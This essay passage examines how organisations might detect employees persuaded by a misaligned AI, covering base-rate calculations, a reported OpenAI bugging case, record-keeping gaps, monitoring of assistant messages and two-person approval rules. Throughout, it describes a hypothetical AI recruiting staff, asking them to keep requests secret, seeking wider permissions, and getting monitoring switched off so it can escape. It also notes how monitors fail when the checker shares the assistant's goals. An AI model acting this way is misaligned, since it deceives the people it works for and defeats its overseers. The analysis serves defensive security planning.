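A lower false-alarm rate would help, but with a hit rate of 60 per cent, it would have to be about 0.012 per cent for a flagged person to be as likely as not to be the insider. That is less than one false alarm in the whole organisation, and debts and bad moods are much more common than that.

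Combining the flag with a different kind of evidence is more realistic. Suppose network monitoring separately flags 60 per cent of insiders and 1 per cent of loyal staff. Only about one loyal employee would have both flags, and a person with both would have a 26 per cent chance of being the insider. But if the first flag caught only 2 per cent of insiders persuaded by an AI, the chance that a person with both flags was such an insider would be 1.2 per cent, the same as with network monitoring alone.

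This assumes that the two flags are unrelated among loyal staff. An engineer with a difficult deadline might be irritable, work late and download a lot of files, all for the same innocent reason. The more often one cause raises both flags, the less the second flag adds to the first.

The calculation changes much more when investigators start from an incident. Suppose they know someone stole a file and only 20 people could have taken it. Now p is 1 in 20, and the original flag, with its 60 per cent hit rate, gives a 61 per cent chance that a flagged person is the thief. Even with a hit rate of 10 per cent, the chance is 21 per cent. Investigators of a known incident can therefore find evidence very useful even if it is nearly useless for screening a whole workforce.

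### The recorder behind the television

A case at OpenAI began with an incident of this kind. On about 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

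Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). Nothing published suggests that an AI persuaded him or anyone else to plant the recorder. The case is relevant because the alleged evidence includes an employee's questions to chatbots.

OpenAI said it identified the employee by using its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company's statement did not explain how the models did this.

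The room had no camera when the recorder went in, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan nearby. He had no authority to use the room. The Associated Press counted about half a dozen occasions in September, while Gioino (2026), in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, counted ten days. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors also say that he left a bag in a printer room that day containing his wallet, his identification and a second recording board.

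In about mid-August, Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people and where the company usually met outside partners. Between 24 and 30 September, someone using an account linked to his wife allegedly asked a chatbot for help building an audio recorder with live listening and encryption. Investigators connected this account to him partly because it shared identifiers with his own. The complaint does not charge his wife, and Gioino reports that it was not known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT.

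The August questions would have been a poor warning sign, because loyal employees often ask where to hold meetings. They became significant only after staff found the recorder. The September requests look suspicious on their own, but they were in a personal account, which an employer could not normally read. OpenAI had not told Gioino whether it received any alert about the prompts before staff found the recorder, so there is no public evidence that chat records gave an early warning.

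Prosecutors also describe some classic warning signs. They say Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself and his family. His lawyers say he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation, planned to spend his paternity leave there and always meant to return.

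Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors accuse the employee of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. OpenAI had said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The accusation and OpenAI's statement could both be true if the files contained something else.

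The foreign connection is still disputed. A magistrate judge granted Alfozan $1 million bail on 24 November, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. His lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

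If an AI ever persuaded someone to hide a recorder, the recorder and the camera footage would be equally useful evidence. But an AI that already worked inside a company's systems might have little need for a hidden microphone. It would more likely seek wider permissions or weaker monitoring, which would leave no hidden device to find, so investigators would have to rely on computer logs and conversation records.

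### Who holds the records

Different people and companies hold these records, and each record has gaps.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a work assistant | The employer, the company that supplies the assistant, or both | Anything the employee discussed elsewhere |
| Conversations in a personal account | The chatbot's provider | The employer normally has no access, and investigators need legal authority |
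| Conversations with a local model, which runs on a person's own computer | The person | No company need have a copy |
| Access and download logs | The employer | The reason for the act |
| Camera footage and door records | The employer | Anything done remotely or out of view |

The gaps in conversation records matter less if the misaligned AI is the employer's own. Nadia may be able to talk to her work assistant only on her employer's systems, where the conversations can be recorded. If the supplier also offers the same model to the public, she could continue the conversation at home, and her employer would have only part of it. A consumer chatbot could also persuade her without her employer having any record.

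Access logs have a different weakness. The subjects of Korbein Schultz's downloads were a better clue than their number, but if Nadia copied the antenna designs she works on every day, neither the subject nor the number of files would stand out. Their destination might, because she would be sending restricted files to an outside server.

The administrator who switches off an AI's monitoring is even harder to spot by looking for unusual behaviour, because changing settings is his job. But the log still contains the change, which is the kind a misaligned AI would want. An organisation could therefore look for changes that give an AI more freedom, whoever makes them.

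This could be much less work than screening people. Suppose the 5,000 employees make 40 such changes a month. A small team could review every one, read the conversations that led to it and ask the administrator why he made it, without having to guess who was unhappy or easily led. The team would also find the unwitting helper, who would probably explain openly that the AI had told him the monitoring was corrupting an experiment.

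### Reading the AI's side of the conversation

If thousands of employees use the same assistant, a program could look for signs of recruitment in what the assistant writes. For example, the assistant might ask someone to keep a request secret, appeal to its own suffering, or repeatedly ask for access that a task does not require. This fits the proposal by Pistillo and colleagues to monitor an AI model as an insider.

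Software can read conversations on this scale, as Moore and colleagues showed with their chat logs. But the conversations in those logs were often extreme, and a reasonable-sounding request for access might be much harder to classify.

There would also be many false alarms. If the assistant sends each of 5,000 employees 50 messages a day and the software wrongly flags one message in a thousand, reviewers will get 250 false alarms a day. These take less work and do less harm than false alarms about people, since a reviewer can often dismiss one by reading a few lines, and no employee becomes a suspect. Reviewers can also compare conversations, because one strange request may be a mistake, but similar requests to a dozen administrators would be hard to explain that way.

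The checking software may also be an AI. If it is the same model as the assistant, it could have the same unintended goals and overlook the messages that matter. A different model would reduce this risk, though two models trained in similar ways might still share some faults. Reviewers cannot rely only on the assistant's visible reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer, to learn its intentions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide.

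Employees could also report strange requests. In MITRE's test with suspicious LinkedIn messages, no more than 39 per cent of employees reported them. That rate is low for catching a single approach, but a misaligned AI might approach several people. If it approached three and each had a 39 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 77 per cent. With ten people, it would be over 99 per cent.

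The true figures would be lower, because people may not recognise a helpful suggestion as an approach, and those who find it convincing have little reason to report it. But reporting software should be easier than reporting a colleague, as long as employees do not expect to become suspects for having talked to it.

### Daily use, attachment and secrecy

A program might instead add new indicators. Heavy AI use is the easiest to measure, and it was common among people whom chatbots drew into a cause. But Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 16 per cent of US employees use AI at work every day.

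In an organisation of 5,000 with the same share, about 800 loyal employees would be daily users. Even if every persuaded insider used AI daily, the chance that a given daily user was the insider would be about 0.12 per cent. That is lower than the chance for an employee picked out by the flag with a hit rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

Daily AI use would be an even weaker sign at an AI company. If 90 per cent of loyal staff used AI every day, an insider would be only 1.1 times as likely as a loyal colleague to do so.

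Attachment to an AI seems closer to what a program is meant to find. Blake Lemoine clearly cared about LaMDA, and many of the Reddit users whom Lopez studied campaigned for their chatbots. But loyal people who talk to a chatbot every day can become attached too. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of persuaded insiders and 5 per cent of loyal employees are attached to an AI. About 250 loyal employees would show the sign, and each person who showed it would have a 0.2 per cent chance of being the insider.

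A program that looks for attachment to an AI would also miss someone who helps one without knowing it, or a safety researcher who gives an AI wider access only because she thinks it will speed up her own project.

How employees feel about their AI assistant is also hard to measure. A program could ask them, but a covert accomplice would have a reason to lie. It could read their conversations with the assistant, but that is intrusive. Or it could ask colleagues to guess, but PERSEREC tried to remove that kind of speculation from its list of behaviours to report.

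Secrecy about using AI looks like a more promising sign, since an AI's covert accomplice has something to hide, but people may also hide their AI use for other reasons. They may fear their work will seem less impressive, or they may have asked a chatbot about an embarrassing illness. Some may prefer a tool their employer has not approved.

More specific signs would have fewer innocent explanations. For example, an employee might put restricted material into a personal chatbot account, or lie about why she changed an AI's permissions. Both are worth investigating whether or not an AI persuaded her, and the first already breaks the rules. The list of warning signs already covers mishandled information and false explanations, so these additions would mainly give security staff new places to look.

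### The cost of watching beliefs

Some people at an AI company will sincerely worry that the company mistreats its models, and others will think its safety rules are too strict. Suppose that 200 of the 5,000 employees have expressed concern about the models' welfare, and that the one persuaded insider is among them. A program that opened a file on each of the 200 would have 199 files on loyal people who had only given an opinion.

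Many of these employees would probably stop giving honest advice about the company's technology, and the program would lose a valuable source of information. If Lemoine had expected a security investigation, he might never have sent his memo to Google's executives, and an open advocate could have become a covert accomplice.

Fear of investigation could also stop people from reporting the AI. Suppose Nadia has spent three weeks talking with her AI assistant about whether it suffers, and it then asks her to send a file to an outside server. She refuses, but the request disturbs her. To report it, she has to admit to the earlier conversations. If her employer treats attachment to an AI as a warning sign, she has a good reason to say nothing, and the security team loses its best witness.

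A single accomplice who helped a dangerous AI escape could do far more harm than a program that made many employees uncomfortable. This is a good argument for monitoring the AI closely and strictly limiting its permissions, but a less convincing one for monitoring employees' opinions. People with security clearances already accept questions about their debts and foreign friends, but monitoring opinions would put hundreds of loyal people under suspicion and could still miss an accomplice who kept quiet. The choice would be harder if someone developed a much more accurate test.

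Conversation records raise a similar problem. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, so an employer who read everything would get a detailed account of the stressors that programs already look for. Employees who knew this might have those conversations on a personal account instead. That would protect their privacy, but if they also discussed work there, the employer would lose the records it most needed.

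A more limited arrangement might keep most of the benefit. Software could check only the assistant's messages. Security staff could open an employee's side of a conversation only after a specific event, such as an unexplained change to the AI's permissions, and with the agreement of someone outside their team. That agreement matters because people who work in security can be insiders too, as the case of Nathan Laatsch shows.

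### A second person's approval

An organisation can also make it harder for one persuaded person to do serious damage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this in a trial safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The example is RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people.

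Under the rule, two people review every change that affects safety, and neither can be the engineer who prompted the agent. The company also withholds the agent's explanation during the first review so that reviewers form their own view of the code first.

The same approach could apply to switching off an AI's monitoring, so that nobody could do it without a colleague's agreement. A covert accomplice would need to deceive or recruit the colleague, and each attempt might expose her. An unwitting helper would have to explain his reason to someone who might know it was false. An open advocate could make her case, and the colleague could refuse. The organisation could apply this rule without knowing about anyone's debts, marriage or opinion of the AI.

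The protection from requiring two approvals depends on whether the AI can influence both people. Suppose it can get one engineer in 50 to approve a harmful change. If the two decisions are independent, both engineers will approve it about once in 2,500 attempts. But the same argument may work on both. If the second engineer agrees 30 per cent of the time when the first has already agreed, the change will get through about once in 167 attempts. Withholding the AI's explanation is meant to keep the decisions independent.

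Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that although the rule protects reviewers from being influenced, they can still miss a well-hidden fault. They add that the agent's description of its code may direct reviewers' attention even when they have not seen its full explanation. Nobody has yet gathered evidence on how well the rule would work. The researchers propose comparing reviewers who see the agent's explanation with reviewers who do not, and checking whether people find fewer faults as they work through more changes.

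A person who has to approve 60 changes a day may stop reading them, so a two-person approval rule would work best for a small number of acts, such as copying model weights or widening an AI's permissions. The rule would not stop an employee from repeating what she has heard, as David Slater did after his classified briefings, because no organisation can ask two people to approve every conversation.

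### What existing guidance covers

Some existing rules apply to a person persuaded by an AI. Official definitions of insider threat do not require a human recruiter or even a bad motive. If Nadia copied classified files to an unauthorised server, she would break the rules on protecting them whether a person or an AI had asked her to.

Rules about reporting contacts apply less well to AI. ODNI's rule on foreign friendships doesn't cover chatbots, though its rule on attempts to obtain classified information is broad enough to include them. But an assistant on a classified network may need to ask for classified documents to do its job, so employees would need more specific advice on which requests to report. For example, a rule could require employees to report an assistant that asks them to conceal something or bypass a security control.

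Safety cases for AI systems can have a gap too. In the RobotCorp example, the chance that the coding agent causes unacceptable harm over three months must be below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues divide this risk equally between harms that involve human malice and those that don't. They then divide the half without malice equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the AI secretly pursues a goal the company did not intend. Separate safety cases would deal with malice and mistakes.

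It isn't clear where a persuaded insider belongs in this classification. The AI's scheming would start the chain of events, but a person would carry out the harmful act, perhaps with good intentions. The researchers assign a harm with several causes to the dominant one, but note that they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. A team working on scheming might therefore leave the persuaded insider to the team working on human malice, which might ignore her because she meant no harm.

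When Barrett and colleagues compared their case with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, they were surprised to find that the case did not consider an AI's "potential malign influence" over employees. They also list a related, unresolved objection that using the agent over time might change employees' behavior in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this objection as highly serious and do not think more evidence or better arguments could remove it.

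RobotCorp's safety case was an unfinished research exercise, so the omission does not show that real companies make the same mistake. But the same gap could occur wherever one team is responsible for the AI and another for the staff. If the AI team discovered that the assistant had been asking administrators for wider access, it would need to tell the staff team which administrators had agreed. If the staff team found an unexplained change to the AI's permissions, it would need access to the conversations that came before the change.
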